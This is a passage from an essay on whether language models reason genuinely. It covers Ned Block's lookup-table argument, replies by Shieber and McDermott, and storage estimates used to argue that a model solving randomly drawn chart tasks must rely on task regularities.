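Someone could accept all the results of such a test and still object that no behaviour can prove "genuine" reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

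The machine would respond as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters thought of the moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

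An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block mentions an estimate that it would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information space and time can hold, and found that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. That may be a good answer for a definition, but it doesn't support the suspicion that Gemini is a lookup table.

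Even the bicycle task would need an enormous table of answers. If each of the ten bars can have any of 100 heights, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible pairs of charts. Storing one of five answers for each would take about 29 million terabytes. The 25.2 billion parameters of Gemma 4 take up about 0.05 terabytes at two bytes each, so the table would be nearly 600 million times larger than the model. A model that succeeds on randomly drawn charts therefore has to use some regularity in the task, such as the fact that takings are sales times price. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answers for multiplying by 13.

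A small collection of rough rules, like the ones researchers found for arithmetic in Llama, could still fit inside the model. The test should include charts in which two years have nearly equal takings, because rough rules are most likely to fail on them.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether Block's table-lookup machine must be unintelligent. If a program worked like a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table by computing all its responses in advance, without programmers having to think them up. McDermott argues that if we would call the original program intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the table, which may just be a faster version of it. One could reply that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling in the table, and that looking up an answer later isn't thinking. The intuition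 that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster doesn't settle this disagreement.

Block's main conclusion still holds after these replies. Two systems can behave the same way for different reasons, so how a system produces its answers matters. This is a good reason to do experiments inside a model, but it doesn't imply that reasoning is impossible to detect. If "genuine" reasoning means that the model isn't reciting stored answers, researchers can test it with new charts. If it means that the intermediate steps determine the answer, they can change a step. If it means that the ability is general, they can try other tasks to see how far it extends. Someone who accepts good results on all of these and still says the reasoning isn't genuine may mean that the model has no conscious understanding of what it's doing. That could be true, but it wouldn't change which year the model picks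 on any chart.
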